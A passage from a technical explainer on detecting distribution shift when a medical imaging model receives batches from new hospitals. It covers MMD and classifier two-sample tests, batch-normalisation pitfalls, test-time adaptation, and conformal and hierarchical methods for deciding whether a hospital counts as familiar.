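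Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 within the reference set, 0.70 within the batch and 0.55 between them. Then MMD² = 0.60 + 0.70 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.20. If 12 of 999 random shuffles give an MMD² of 0.20 or more, the p-value is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.013 and the monitor raises an alarm.

With a Gaussian kernel, the true MMD is 0 only if the two distributions are identical, so a large enough batch will reveal any difference in the features. The batch size needed depends on the kernel. A common rule sets the width σ to the median distance between images. In their 2024 study of retinal images, Koch and colleagues instead trained a neural network to supply the kernel's features, making the MMD between the two sets of training images as large as possible.

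The calculation covers every pair of images, so the computation required grows with the square of the number of images. Koch and colleagues had to shrink their images from 512 to 96 pixels across to fit the calculation into memory. Their formula also assumes two sets of equal size, but a reference set is usually much larger than one night's batch. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) removes this restriction and finds that the detection rate rises when the test uses every available image.

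### A classifier that tries to recognise the batch

Another approach is to train a network to tell new images from reference images. If both sets come from the same distribution, the network can only guess when it sees further images. The test has four steps:

1. Split the reference set and the new images into a training part and a test part.
2. Train a network f on the training part to give reference images higher scores than new ones.
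3. On m test images from each set, compute the difference between the average scores, t = (1/m) Σ f(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ f(yⱼ).
4. Shuffle the labels of the test images to obtain a p-value.

The separate test part is essential because a large network can memorise its training images, and would then tell apart even two random halves of the same hospital's data.

A simpler version counts how many test images the network assigns to the correct set. With 100 images from each set, guessing gets about 100 of the 200 right, and about 113 correct answers are enough for a p-value below 0.05. The network can therefore misclassify about 43% of the images and still show that the batch differs.

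All three tests need unlabelled images from the new hospital. The KS test uses the outputs of the existing diagnostic model, so it needs no training images, and neither does an MMD test with a fixed kernel. Both can run on the first night. The classifier test and MMD with a trained kernel also need training images from the new hospital. At 200 images a night, collecting 1,000 training images takes five nights, so a hospital that wants the classifier test would need to use the KS test or fixed-kernel MMD in the meantime.

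### How the tests performed on 130,486 retinal images

Koch and colleagues compared the KS, trained-kernel and classifier tests on images from EyePACS, a company in California. They used 130,486 images from 31,805 patients. All the images were of at least adequate quality and came with a record of the patient's sex, ethnicity and grade of diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes). The diagnostic model was a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network.

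The model's sensitivity, the share of diseased images it detects, varied widely between ethnic groups. For referable disease (grade 2 or above on a scale from 0 to 4), it was 0.66 overall but ranged from 0.50 for Native American patients to 0.79 for Indian patients. The lowest value is uncertain because the test set had only 261 images of Native American patients, of which about 45 showed referable disease, judging by the reported accuracy. But sensitivity was almost as low for white patients, at 0.54, measured on 2,977 images. Koch and colleagues built the model only to study the tests and consider it unsuitable for clinical use without recalibration.

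They then simulated new sources by selecting only patients with other eye diseases, only one ethnic group, only images of merely adequate quality, or only women. The table gives the detection rate by number of test images, after training on 1,000 images from each side.

| New batch contains only | Test | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with other eye diseases | Classifier | 0.36 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
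| | Trained kernel | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| One ethnic group | Classifier | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| | Trained kernel | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Images of adequate quality | Classifier | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| | Trained kernel | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Women | Classifier | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| | Trained kernel | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

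The classifier test did best overall. Its detection rate for the shift in image quality rose from 14% with 10 test images to 81% with 100 images and 100% with 500. The kernel test used smaller images, but that explains only part of its lower detection rate. When both tests used images 96 pixels across, the classifier detected the quality shift 98% of the time with 500 test images, compared with 42% for the kernel test.

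The KS test matched the classifier for patients with other eye diseases, detecting the shift perfectly from 100 images, probably because those diseases change the model's predictions. It did worse on most other shifts, which Koch and colleagues partly attribute to the Bonferroni correction.

A change in patient sex, which human experts cannot see in a retinal image, was by far the hardest to detect. The classifier's detection rates in the table, between 0.04 and 0.08, are close to its false-alarm rate of about 0.05. The detection rate reached 0.79 with 30,000 training images and 500 test images, but a clinic that takes 200 images a night would need 150 nights to collect the training images.

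Images too poor to interpret were at the other extreme, and the reference set contained none of them. The classifier reliably detected a batch of these images with 100 training images and about 50 test images.

The classifier test also depends on a capable network. For the quality shift with 100 test images, replacing the ResNet-50 with an 18-layer version lowered the detection rate from 0.81 to 0.74. With a network of only four convolutional layers, the rate was 0.06, rising to 0.18 with 500 test images. When the test finds no difference between patients, the network may therefore be too weak to detect one.

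Koch and colleagues had left classifier tests out of their 2022 study because earlier work on simpler images had found trained kernels more powerful. They suspect classifier tests later proved more powerful because researchers have much more experience training classifiers than kernels. They created all their shifts by selecting images within one collection. A real new hospital may differ in several ways at once, which would probably make it easier to detect.

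### Why a shift towards the majority is hardest to see

About 70% of the EyePACS images came from Latin American patients. A batch containing only this group was harder to detect than one containing only white, African or Asian patients. The classifier needed 2,000 training images to detect it almost perfectly, and the other two tests failed.

The reason is that the reference set already consists mostly of the same patients. Let π be the majority's share of the reference set, G the distribution of its images and R that of everyone else's. The reference distribution is P = πG + (1 − π)R, so a batch drawn only from the majority differs from it by

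- G − P = (1 − π)(G − R)

Latin American patients supplied 70% of the images (π = 0.70), so comparing a batch of them with the full reference set leaves only 30% of any difference between their average and everyone else's. For Asian patients, who supplied about 5%, 95% of the difference remains. If both groups differ equally from the rest, a simple test on averages needs about (0.95/0.30)² ≈ 10 times as many images to detect a Latin American batch as an Asian one.

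The same limit applies to a perfect classifier. If it recognises every Latin American patient and assigns them all to the new batch, it will classify the whole batch correctly but only 30% of the reference images, those showing other patients. Its accuracy will be 65% if the two sets are equal in size. For a batch of Asian patients, the same strategy gives 97.5%. A batch of women is also hard to detect, both because women make up 60% of the images and because sex is difficult to recognise from a retina.

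The change in the model's average performance shrinks by the same factor, so a shift towards the majority usually matters less as well. Sensitivity was 0.66 for Latin American patients, the same as for all patients together.

### Batch normalisation can erase a new scanner

A monitor that takes its features from inside a neural network can lose the difference it is looking for. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each internal value z:

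- z′ = γ(z − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of z, γ and β are learned constants, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. During training, the network computes μ and σ² from the current batch and keeps a running average of them. In normal use it applies the stored averages, so one patient's result does not depend on the others in the batch. But an engineer can make the network recompute μ and σ² on each incoming batch, either deliberately or by accidentally leaving it in training mode.

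Suppose z has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in the reference set, and a new scanner adds 3 to every value. If we leave out γ, β and ε, normalising with the stored statistics gives the new images an average of (13 − 10)/2 = 1.5, which is easy to detect. Normalising with the batch's own statistics gives (13 − 13)/2 = 0, the same as in the reference set. Multiplying every value by a constant, as a change in contrast might do, also has no effect after normalisation with the batch's own statistics. The offset disappears completely only if the whole batch comes from the new scanner, which is the case the monitor is meant to detect.

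Recomputing the statistics also makes each patient's prediction depend on who else is in the batch. *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview* (2026) therefore forbids recomputing them in its main evaluation protocol. A monitor can avoid the problem by taking its features from a frozen copy of the network that uses the stored statistics. Networks without batch normalisation are not affected. *MedAdaptAgent* (2026) tried resetting the statistics in two transformer networks, which use a different kind of normalisation, and their AUC changed by 0.000.

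A monitor can use the same effect as a signal by comparing the two modes. Song, Song and Ermon (2019) did this in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*, using generative models, which estimate how probable an image is. They measured improbability in bits per dimension, where higher values mean less probable images.

| Model trained on | Images | Stored statistics | Batch statistics |
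|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Clothing | 2.92 | 2.94 |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 1.74 | 9.47 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.48 | 3.51 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 2.44 | 11.10 |

With stored statistics, the model gave the unfamiliar images a higher probability than the familiar ones, the same puzzle that led to the typicality test. Switching to batch statistics made the unfamiliar images far less probable and hardly changed the probability of the familiar ones. This is partly because unfamiliar images can vary little, and dividing by their own small standard deviation moves them out of the dense centre of the model's distribution.

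Song and colleagues scored each image by placing it in batches where either 10% or 90% of the images were new and measuring how much its log-probability changed. This score separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an AUC of 0.89 to 1.00 in 16 comparisons, including one between clothing and Japanese characters, which could not be separated using ordinary probabilities.

Larger batches strengthen the signal. In *DisCoPatch*, Caetano, Viviers and colleagues (2025) trained a network to distinguish real photographs from artificial ones and used its score to find unfamiliar images. The AUC was 0.38 with stored statistics, but with batch statistics it rose to 0.65 for single images, 0.96 for batches of 32 and 1.00 for batches of 256. Every batch was either entirely familiar or entirely unfamiliar, which they regard as impractical for many applications, so their final method builds each batch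 from patches of one image. A night's scans from one hospital come much closer to being all familiar or all unfamiliar, although nobody in either study tried the method on medical images.

### Adapting the model to a batch from one source

Recomputing the normalisation statistics is also the simplest form of test-time adaptation, in which a model adapts to new images without using their diagnoses. According to *Bridging the Gap*, this step provides most of the benefit of most such methods in networks with batch normalisation. Recomputing the statistics can therefore help the diagnostic model read images from a new scanner, even though it hides that scanner from the monitor.

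Batches from a single source suit this kind of adaptation. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) found that batches of 64 work well when all the images have the same type of distortion, but not when 15 types are mixed. Larger batches helped with the mixture, but adapting to each distortion separately still worked better. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy for Open-Set Test-time Adaptation* (2026) reports that unfamiliar images do much more damage when they share a batch with familiar ones than when they are in separate batches.

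A batch from a single source can still mislead the adaptation if the disease is unusually common or rare there. An internal value that responds to disease will have a higher mean in a batch with many sick patients, and subtracting that mean makes those patients look more ordinary. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers* (2026) found this problem in plants. Recomputing the statistics made a ResNet-50 worse in all six transfers between datasets and lowered its average F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, by 0.119. Across the models tested, the harm tended to grow with the difference in disease frequencies. That difference can be large in medicine, as with pneumonia at Mount Sinai and NIH.

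More ambitious methods also retrain part of the network. A well-known one, Tent, adjusts γ and β to make the model's predictions more confident, by lowering their entropy:

- H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Greater confidence helps only if the predictions are mostly right. In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) trained a tumour classifier on one Camelyon hospital and adapted it to others, where about half of the patches were normal. At hospital 4, the model initially classified 62.8% of patches as normal, and adaptation improved this to 52.4%. At hospital 5, adaptation raised the share classified as normal from 85.0% to 100%.

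This happens because the new hospital's staining or scanner moves many tumour patches across the model's decision boundary, into the region it classifies as normal. Lowering the entropy then moves them further into that region. Averages can hide this failure. Tent raised one network's average accuracy over all pairs of hospitals from 87.4% to 87.9%, even though it reduced accuracy to chance on a substantial fraction of the pairs.

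Nielen and colleagues propose dividing each image's entropy by the number of classes times the share of images that received the same prediction. At hospital 5, a patch classified as normal would initially get a weight of 1/(2 × 0.85) = 0.59, and one classified as tumour would get 1/(2 × 0.15) = 3.33. This weighting prevented every collapse and raised average accuracy to 96.5%. They warn that the method may work less well when the classes are very unequal. Screening clinics have such an imbalance because nearly everyone is healthy.

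High confidence is also a poor guide to whether an adaptation has worked. *MedAdaptAgent* examined ten transfers of a network that outlines structures in medical images. A rule that always picked the version with the lowest entropy, and so the highest confidence, replaced the original in nine cases and made the result worse in five. A stricter rule, which required several label-free indicators to agree, replaced the original only twice, and neither replacement made the result worse.

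A hospital should therefore run the batch test on the original model before adapting it. At hospital 5, the model classified 85% of patches as normal, which would be a clear warning. If it classifies about half of its reference patches as normal, the KS statistic on its outputs is at least 0.35, and with 100 patches in each set the p-value is far below 0.01.

### Training on a single domain can remove the evidence

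Features can also fail because the network never learned the relevant information. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) studies networks trained on images from a single domain, such as colon tissue. Knowing that a slide shows colon tissue does not help the network identify the type of colon tissue, so training does not reward it for keeping that information.

They turn this into a theorem. Let an image consist of two independent parts, x_d for the domain and x_y for the class y, and let z be the network's representation. An idealised training process keeps z as simple as possible while preserving what it reveals about y, by minimising

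- I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, and β sets the balance between the two aims. Yang and colleagues prove that the best representation that still determines the class has I(x_d; z) = 0. It contains nothing at all about the domain.

Real networks do not compress this thoroughly, but the experiments show a large loss. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on colon tissue and tested it on foreign images, including digits, street numbers and chest X-rays. With a threshold strict enough to catch 95% of these, a simple confidence check also flagged 53.0% of ordinary colon images. A check using DINOv2, a general-purpose network with no training on colon tissue, flagged almost no ordinary colon images. But DINOv2 did badly at detecting types of colon tissue absent from the training data, with 67.4% false flags. Yang and colleagues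 therefore use DINOv2 to reject foreign images, then apply the specialised network.

Fine-tuning DINOv2 on a single domain brings the problem back. In a follow-up, *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) measured the false-flag rate of a Mahalanobis detector on eight single-domain datasets, two of tissue and six of non-medical images such as food and satellite pictures, again at 95% detection of foreign images. The rate was 1.1% with the original DINOv2, 22.3% after fine-tuning, and 25.6% with a ResNet-50. Training the ResNet-50 to predict some of DINOv2's features as well as the image classes lowered its rate to 13.9%, still far above the original DINOv2's.

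These results do not contradict the finding that pathology foundation models encode which hospital an image came from, because those models learn without diagnostic labels. The evidence for scanners is only indirect, because Yang and colleagues tested foreign images that differ from colon tissue much more than images from one scanner differ from those of another.

The risk is greatest when the monitor uses only the outputs or internal representation of a diagnostic model trained at one hospital. The classifier test avoids this risk because it learns its own features from the pixels and is trained to separate the two sources. Until the new hospital has supplied enough images to train the classifier, a monitor can apply MMD with a fixed kernel to the features of a frozen general-purpose network.

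## Deciding what counts as familiar: patients, known hospitals or hospitals in general

A permutation test can raise false alarms on a batch from a single hospital, even one that took part in the validation. Whoever builds the monitor therefore has to decide what a familiar batch is, and there are three reasonable null hypotheses:

- Pooled-patient hypothesis: the batch is a random draw from all the patients in the reference set.
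- Known-hospital hypothesis: the batch comes from one of the hospitals in the reference set, no matter which.
- Comparable-hospital hypothesis: the batch comes from a hospital that is exchangeable with those in the reference set but need not be one of them.

Each needs its own procedure, and the same batch can cause an alarm under one hypothesis and not under another.

### A pooled test raises an alarm on almost any single hospital

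The retinal screening company validated its model at 12 hospitals, and tonight's batch might come from one of them, hospital 5. Hospital 5 supplied a twelfth of the reference set, so comparing the batch with the whole set retains 11/12 of any difference between hospital 5 and the others. Some difference always exists, if only because of the camera, and a large enough batch will reveal it. The resulting alarm is statistically correct, since the batch is not a random draw from the reference set, but it doesn't help the staff because the company has already validated the model at hospital 5.

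How soon this happens depends on how alike the patients within a hospital are. The intraclass correlation r is the share of the total variance that lies between hospitals. With τ² for the variance between hospitals and σ² for the variance within them, as before,

- r = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

This is also the correlation between two patients from the same randomly drawn hospital. If each of m patients has variance v, their sum has m variance terms of size v and m(m − 1) covariance terms of size rv. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the average:

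- Var(average) = (v/m) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, the variance of a single-hospital average divided by the variance of an average of m unrelated patients. With m = 200 and r = 0.05 it is 1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95, so the 200 patients provide as much information about hospitals in general as 200/10.95, or about 18, unrelated patients. The nineteenfold variance in the earlier example was also a design effect, with r = 0.091.

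The next table shows what the design effect does to a simple pooled test on averages with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. It assumes r = 0.05, normally distributed hospital averages, and a very large reference set from many hospitals.

| Patients in the batch | Design effect | Equivalent number of unrelated patients | Actual false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.45 | 7 | 10% |
| 50 | 3.45 | 14 | 29% |
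| 200 | 10.95 | 18 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 50.95 | 20 | 78% |
| 10,000 | 500.95 | 20 | 93% |

The rates are only slightly lower for a hospital that is one of twelve in the reference set. They are also for a single measurement, and real monitors use hundreds. A classifier test that recognised hospitals as well as the network Zech and colleagues trained would need only a few test images to raise an alarm.

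The third column levels off at 1/r = 20 because additional patients eventually add almost nothing to what earlier ones have shown about their hospital. The same limit applies to each hospital in the reference set, so twelve hospitals count as at most 12 × 20 = 240 unrelated patients, even if each supplies 10,000.

Several images of one patient create the same problem on a smaller scale. If 50 patients have four images each, and two images of the same patient have a correlation of 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.8 and the 200 images count as about 71 independent ones. A monitor can avoid this by using one image per patient, or by keeping each patient's images together when it shuffles.

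The pooled-patient hypothesis suits some monitors. If a teleradiology service reads a mix of cases from the hospitals in its reference set, in roughly the same proportions as in that set, it can use the hypothesis to detect a change in the mix.

### Why per-patient p-values cannot simply be combined

A hospital that already runs a per-patient check might try to build a batch test from it by turning each patient's score into a p-value and combining the p-values. The usual conversion is a conformal p-value, which ranks the new patient among n familiar patients, called the calibration set:

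- p = (1 + number of calibration patients with a score at least as high) / (n + 1)

For one new patient who is exchangeable with the calibration patients, this p-value is valid whichever score is used. Fisher's method combines m p-values into the statistic −2 Σ log pᵢ and compares it with a chi-square distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. The comparison assumes the p-values are independent.

The p-values are not independent, because every new patient is compared with the same calibration set. If that set contains few high scores, all the new patients look a little too unusual. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, prove that any two of the p-values have a correlation of 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of calibration patients, and that applying the same transformation to both, such as a logarithm, leaves the correlation unchanged. With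 1,000 calibration patients the correlation is only about 0.001, but the design effect adds it up over all m patients in the batch, giving 1 + (m − 1)/(n + 2), which is close to 1 + m/n.

Fisher's method with a nominal rate of 5% therefore raises too many false alarms when the batch is large compared with the calibration set. Bates and colleagues derive a formula for large samples that gives a false alarm rate of 6.7% when the calibration set is five times the size of the batch, 12% when the two are equal, and 20.5% when the batch is three times the size of the calibration set. The rate approaches 50% as the batch grows further.

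Those rates are averages over the calibration sets a hospital might have collected. A real monitor uses the same set every night, so if that set produces too many false alarms, it will keep doing so. With 1,000 calibration patients and batches of 200, the same theory implies that about one set in ten has a long-run false-alarm rate above 14%. When batches are three times the size of the calibration set, about one set in ten has a rate above 71.7%.

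There are two remedies. One is to raise the alarm threshold. If c is the usual chi-square threshold and γ = m/n, the corrected threshold is

- c√(1 + γ) − 2m(√(1 + γ) − 1)

For 200 patients and a calibration set of 1,000, the corrected threshold is 452.2 instead of 447.6. *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023) uses this correction and notes that the proof covers large samples in which the batch and the calibration set grow at the same rate. The correction fixes the false-alarm rate averaged over possible calibration sets, but the rate can still be too high for a particular set that is unrepresentative by chance.

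The other remedy is to enlarge the p-values so that they are valid for, say, 90% of the calibration sets one might draw. In an example by Bates and colleagues with 1,000 calibration patients, a p-value of 0.025 becomes 0.038. Given the calibration set, these p-values are independent, so Fisher's method works again, but the detection rate is lower.

Neither remedy accounts for correlation between patients from the same hospital. Both assume that the new patients are independent draws from the distribution behind the calibration set, but patients from one hospital share a camera, an operator and a neighbourhood. If the logarithms of the p-values have a within-hospital correlation of 0.05, which is about fifty times the correlation that the calibration set causes, Fisher's method has a false-alarm rate of roughly 31% for 200 patients. The corrected threshold hardly lowers this rate.

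### Testing against each known hospital

Under the known-hospital hypothesis, the monitor compares the batch separately with each hospital's reference patients, using any of the batch tests already described. This gives one p-value per hospital, and the monitor raises an alarm only if the largest is 0.05 or less.

Running twelve tests would normally call for a Bonferroni correction, but not here. Suppose the batch really comes from hospital 5. The largest p-value is at least as large as p₅, so

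- P(largest p ≤ 0.05) ≤ P(p₅ ≤ 0.05) ≤ 0.05

A batch from a known hospital causes a false alarm only if the test against that hospital rejects it, which happens at most 5% of the time, however many other hospitals there are. If eleven p-values are below 0.001 and the one for hospital 5 is 0.21, the batch counts as familiar.

Jayawardana, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis-Driven Deep Learning for Out of Distribution Detection*, apply this kind of comparison to bacteria. A laboratory grows one strain and photographs many of its cells, so the images form a homogeneous batch by design. A revision from October 2025 calls the method Homogeneous OoD (HOoD), describes the images as replicate measurements, and combines the p-values from the known groups. In the 2024 version, the test against one known group works as follows:

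1. Pass the new images and the known group's images through the trained network, and compute several OOD scores for each image, such as its distance from the five most similar training images.
2. Measure how much the scores differ between images in the same group, and average this over the two groups.
3. Shuffle the images between the groups 3,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the images within a group are at least as similar as in the real grouping.

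If the batch really differs from the known group, few shuffles will produce groups whose members are as alike as those in the true grouping. The researchers used images from 21 strains of five species. They trained one classifier on three of the species and another on the remaining two, then compared samples of 100 images. Most pairs of strains differed significantly unless they belonged to the same species.

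That is useful for a species classifier, because a new strain of a known species should count as familiar. A monitor for hospitals might likewise accept a new clinic with the same camera as hospital 5 and similar patients. But with enough patients in a batch and detailed enough features, every new hospital differs from all twelve, so the installer learns little from an alarm on the first night at a new site.

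Splitting the reference set by hospital also makes each comparison less precise. With 200 patients per hospital and a batch of 200, a simple test on averages detects a difference of 0.28 standard deviations 80% of the time. Against the pool of 2,400, treated as unrelated patients, it detects a difference of 0.21 equally often. The detection rate falls further because the batch has to differ detectably from every hospital, including the most similar one.

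Mixed batches can also cause false alarms. If half of tonight's images come from hospital 3 and half from hospital 7, the batch may not match the data from any one hospital, even though the model has been validated on both. To avoid this, the service would have to sort its queue by hospital first.

The known-hospital hypothesis is therefore most useful after installation. Once a new hospital has checked the model on its own patients, those patients can be added to the reference set as hospital 13, and later alarms will mean something has changed.

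### Ranking a new hospital among the known ones

On the first night, the more useful question is whether the new hospital differs from the known ones more than they differ from each other. The comparable-hospital hypothesis expresses this by treating each hospital as one observation. Let Tₖ be a score for how unusual hospital k is, such as the MMD between its patients and those of the other hospitals, and let T_new be the score of the new one. The p-value is the same rank calculation as for patients, with hospitals in their place:

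- p = (1 + number of known hospitals with Tₖ ≥ T_new) / (K + 1)

If the new hospital is exchangeable with the K known ones, it has the highest score with probability 1/(K + 1), ignoring ties, because all K + 1 hospitals are equally likely to rank first. This is also the smallest p-value the formula can give, since the count in the numerator cannot be negative.

With 12 known hospitals, the smallest possible p-value is 1/13 ≈ 0.077, so a test at the 5% level can never raise an alarm, however unusual the new hospital's images are and however many patients it sends. To reach 0.05, the company needs K + 1 ≥ 20, or at least 19 known hospitals. A 1% test needs 99. If both unusually high and unusually low scores should count, a 5% test needs 39.

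Medical datasets often fall short of these numbers. With the five hospitals in Camelyon17, the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17. With the 34 centres in the comparison by Kömen and colleagues, it is 0.029. A company with 12 hospitals can accept a false-alarm rate of 7.7%, recruit seven more hospitals to lower it to 5%, or do without this test.

With 19 known hospitals, the test can raise an alarm, but it may still miss many problem hospitals. Suppose the scores of ordinary hospitals follow a normal distribution, and those of problem hospitals follow the same distribution shifted up by two standard deviations. The test then detects 56% of problem hospitals, or 85% if the shift is three standard deviations. Even an unlimited number of known hospitals would raise these figures only to 64% and 91%, because the scores of ordinary hospitals vary too.

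The false-alarm rate here is also per hospital. About one ordinary hospital in twenty will trigger an alarm, and it may trigger one every night because its camera and patients stay much the same.

### Old and new hospitals need the same scoring

The rank is meaningful only if nothing but the hospital itself could have raised the new hospital's score. If the company compares each known hospital with a pool that includes it, but compares the new hospital with a pool that excludes it, the known hospitals will look more ordinary than they are. With 12 hospitals of equal size, each known hospital's difference from the rest shrinks by a twelfth. The choice of features can introduce the same bias. A diagnostic model tends to be more confident on images from hospitals that supplied its training data, so a score based on confidence would rank almost any new hospital as unusual.

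The score can also depend on batch size. Suppose it is the distance between a hospital's average and the overall average. With r = 0.05 and a total variance of 1, an average over 20 patients has a variance of 0.05 + 0.95/20 = 0.0975, while an average over 5,000 patients has a variance of 0.0502. A new hospital with 20 patients would often score higher than older ones with thousands, just because its average is noisier.

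A fair procedure for 19 known hospitals and a new batch of 200 patients would be:

1. Choose a frozen network that none of the 20 hospitals helped to train, and use its features for all of them.
2. Draw 200 patients from each known hospital, if possible from a single night, as in the new batch.
3. For each of the 20 hospitals in turn, compute the MMD between its 200 patients and the pooled patients of the other 19.
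4. Rank the new hospital's MMD among the 20.

The pool used to score the known hospitals includes the new hospital's patients, so that relabelling the hospitals would not change the calculation. Alternatively, the company could set some known hospitals aside as the pool and rank the new one among the rest. With 12 known hospitals, setting four aside leaves eight and raises the smallest possible p-value to 1/9, or about 0.11.

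Research on group anomalies, such as an unusual cluster of galaxies among other clusters, provides a ready-made hospital score. In *Isolation Distributional Kernel*, Ting, Xu and colleagues (2020) reduce each group to a single point by averaging its members' features, then look for unusual points. Their kernel adapts to the data by repeatedly picking a few data points at random and drawing a sphere around each that reaches to its nearest neighbour in the sample. Two images count as similar if they often fall into the same sphere. The method needs no training, and its computing time grows in proportion to the number of images rather than to its square. It does not supply a false-alarm rate, which would still have to come from the rank. The spheres should be built from all the hospitals, including the new one, so that the new hospital is treated like the others.

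### The same limit in hierarchical conformal prediction

The 1/(K + 1) limit also arises in a related problem, predicting the outcome of one patient from a new hospital. In *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018) use the same two levels of sampling, groups and the observations within them. They treat a new observation from a known group and one from a new group as separate tasks, which matches the distinction between the known-hospital and comparable-hospital hypotheses.

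One way to handle a new hospital is to draw one patient at random from each of the K known hospitals. These patients are exchangeable with the first patient from the new hospital, so ordinary conformal prediction applies. However, this reduces thousands of patients to K, and a 95% interval with two finite ends needs at least 39 hospitals. Repeating the draw and averaging the p-values makes better use of the data but lowers the guaranteed coverage from 95% to 90%, although in practice coverage stays close to 95%.

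Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, keep all the patients and weight them instead. They assume hierarchical exchangeability, which means that the hospitals are exchangeable with each other and so are the patients within each hospital. Their method, hierarchical conformal prediction (HCP), produces a set of possible diagnoses that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It starts from a score s(x, y) for how badly diagnosis y fits image x, for example 1 minus the model's probability for y. The prediction set contains every y whose score is at most a threshold t, which HCP finds as follows:

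- Each of the K calibration hospitals gets a total weight of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among its patients' scores.
- The remaining weight of 1/(K + 1) goes to a score of infinity, which stands in for the new hospital.
- The threshold t is the smallest value with at least 95% of the total weight at or below it.

With 12 hospitals, the finite scores carry only 12/13 = 92.3% of the weight. No finite threshold reaches 95%, so t is infinite and the prediction set for every retinal patient contains all five grades of disease. These sets satisfy the guarantee but give no information about the patient's grade. With 19 hospitals, the finite scores carry exactly 95% of the weight, so the guarantee holds with t equal to the highest score of any patient in the calibration set.

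Equal weights also stop one large hospital from dominating the threshold. If one hospital supplied 9,000 of 10,000 patients, ordinary conformal prediction would set the threshold almost entirely from that hospital's patients. HCP gives that hospital the same total weight as a clinic with 50 patients. The two methods are the same when every hospital supplies one patient.

Having few hospitals also makes HCP's prediction sets larger, even where the method works. At a target of 90%, 12 hospitals are enough, but the threshold has to be the 97.5th percentile of the weighted finite scores (0.90 × 13/12 = 0.975). Lee and colleagues prove that, if no two scores are equal, coverage exceeds its target by at most 2/(K + 1). With 99 calibration hospitals, a 95% set therefore has coverage between 95% and 97%.

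This coverage applies to one patient from a randomly drawn hospital. Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, give a guarantee for the whole batch instead. For each known hospital, they find the threshold that would cover 95% of its patients, then take a high quantile of those thresholds. The result covers at least 95% of the new hospital's batch with a probability of, say, 90%. The number of known hospitals again limits that probability, and twelve are enough for 90% but not for 95%.

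The same method can fix the per-patient check that flagged 2% of patients at eleven of the retinal hospitals and 38% at the twelfth. For each hospital, the company finds the threshold that would flag 5% of its patients, then uses the highest of the twelve, which will come from the hospital with the unusual camera. The check then has at most a 1/13 chance of flagging more than 5% of patients at a comparable new hospital. However, it will flag almost nobody at the other eleven hospitals and will miss more of the unusual patients there.

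Duchi and colleagues also need to treat known and new hospitals alike when data are scarce. One of their methods refits the prediction model once for each hospital, leaving out that hospital's data, and then measures the model's errors on those data. To preserve the coverage guarantee, the final interval has to cover the full range of the refitted models' predictions. A narrower interval based on quantiles failed to reach its stated coverage in their experiments.

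### Using the new hospital's first patients

HCP treats the new hospital as completely unknown, even after that hospital has examined its first hundred patients. Simply adding those patients to the calibration set as a thirteenth hospital would break the symmetry, because the known hospitals have their full numbers of patients, while the new hospital's number depends on when someone runs the calculation.

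Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, restore the symmetry by lending the new hospital a size. If it has o patients with known diagnoses so far, the method proceeds as follows:

1. Keep the known hospitals that have more than o patients.
2. Pick one of these at random as the donor, pretend that the new hospital will eventually have as many patients as the donor, and remove the donor from the calibration set.
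3. At every remaining hospital, old or new, use the first o/2 patients to adjust the predictions to local conditions.
4. Give each hospital equal weight and divide it among its other patients. At the new hospital, the share of the patients who have not yet arrived goes to infinity.

Suppose each of the 12 known hospitals has 200 patients and the new one has 120. Removing the donor leaves 11 known hospitals and the new one, each with a weight of 1/12. The company uses 60 of the new hospital's patients to adjust the predictions, which leaves 140 of the 200 it is pretended to have. Of those 140, 80 have not arrived, so the weight at infinity is (80/140)/12 = 4.8%, compared with 7.7% without the first patients. Because the weight is now below 5%, a 95% prediction set has a finite threshold, although the company still has only 12 hospitals.

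The prediction improves because it now draws on this hospital's own patients, so the company relies less on hospitals in general. These first patients do not lower the smallest p-value the hospital-level rank test can produce. Their diagnoses must also be confirmed, which may take weeks. So far, Mallick and colleagues have tested the method on simulated data and on incomes from a US census survey, not on hospitals.

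### When the known hospitals are not a fair sample

All of these methods for new hospitals assume that a new hospital is exchangeable with the validation hospitals, but companies rarely choose validation hospitals in a way that justifies this. They tend to work with academic centres, which have research staff and digital archives, and then sell the model to community hospitals with older equipment and less severe cases. Knowing that a hospital is new is then informative, because new hospitals are usually not academic centres.

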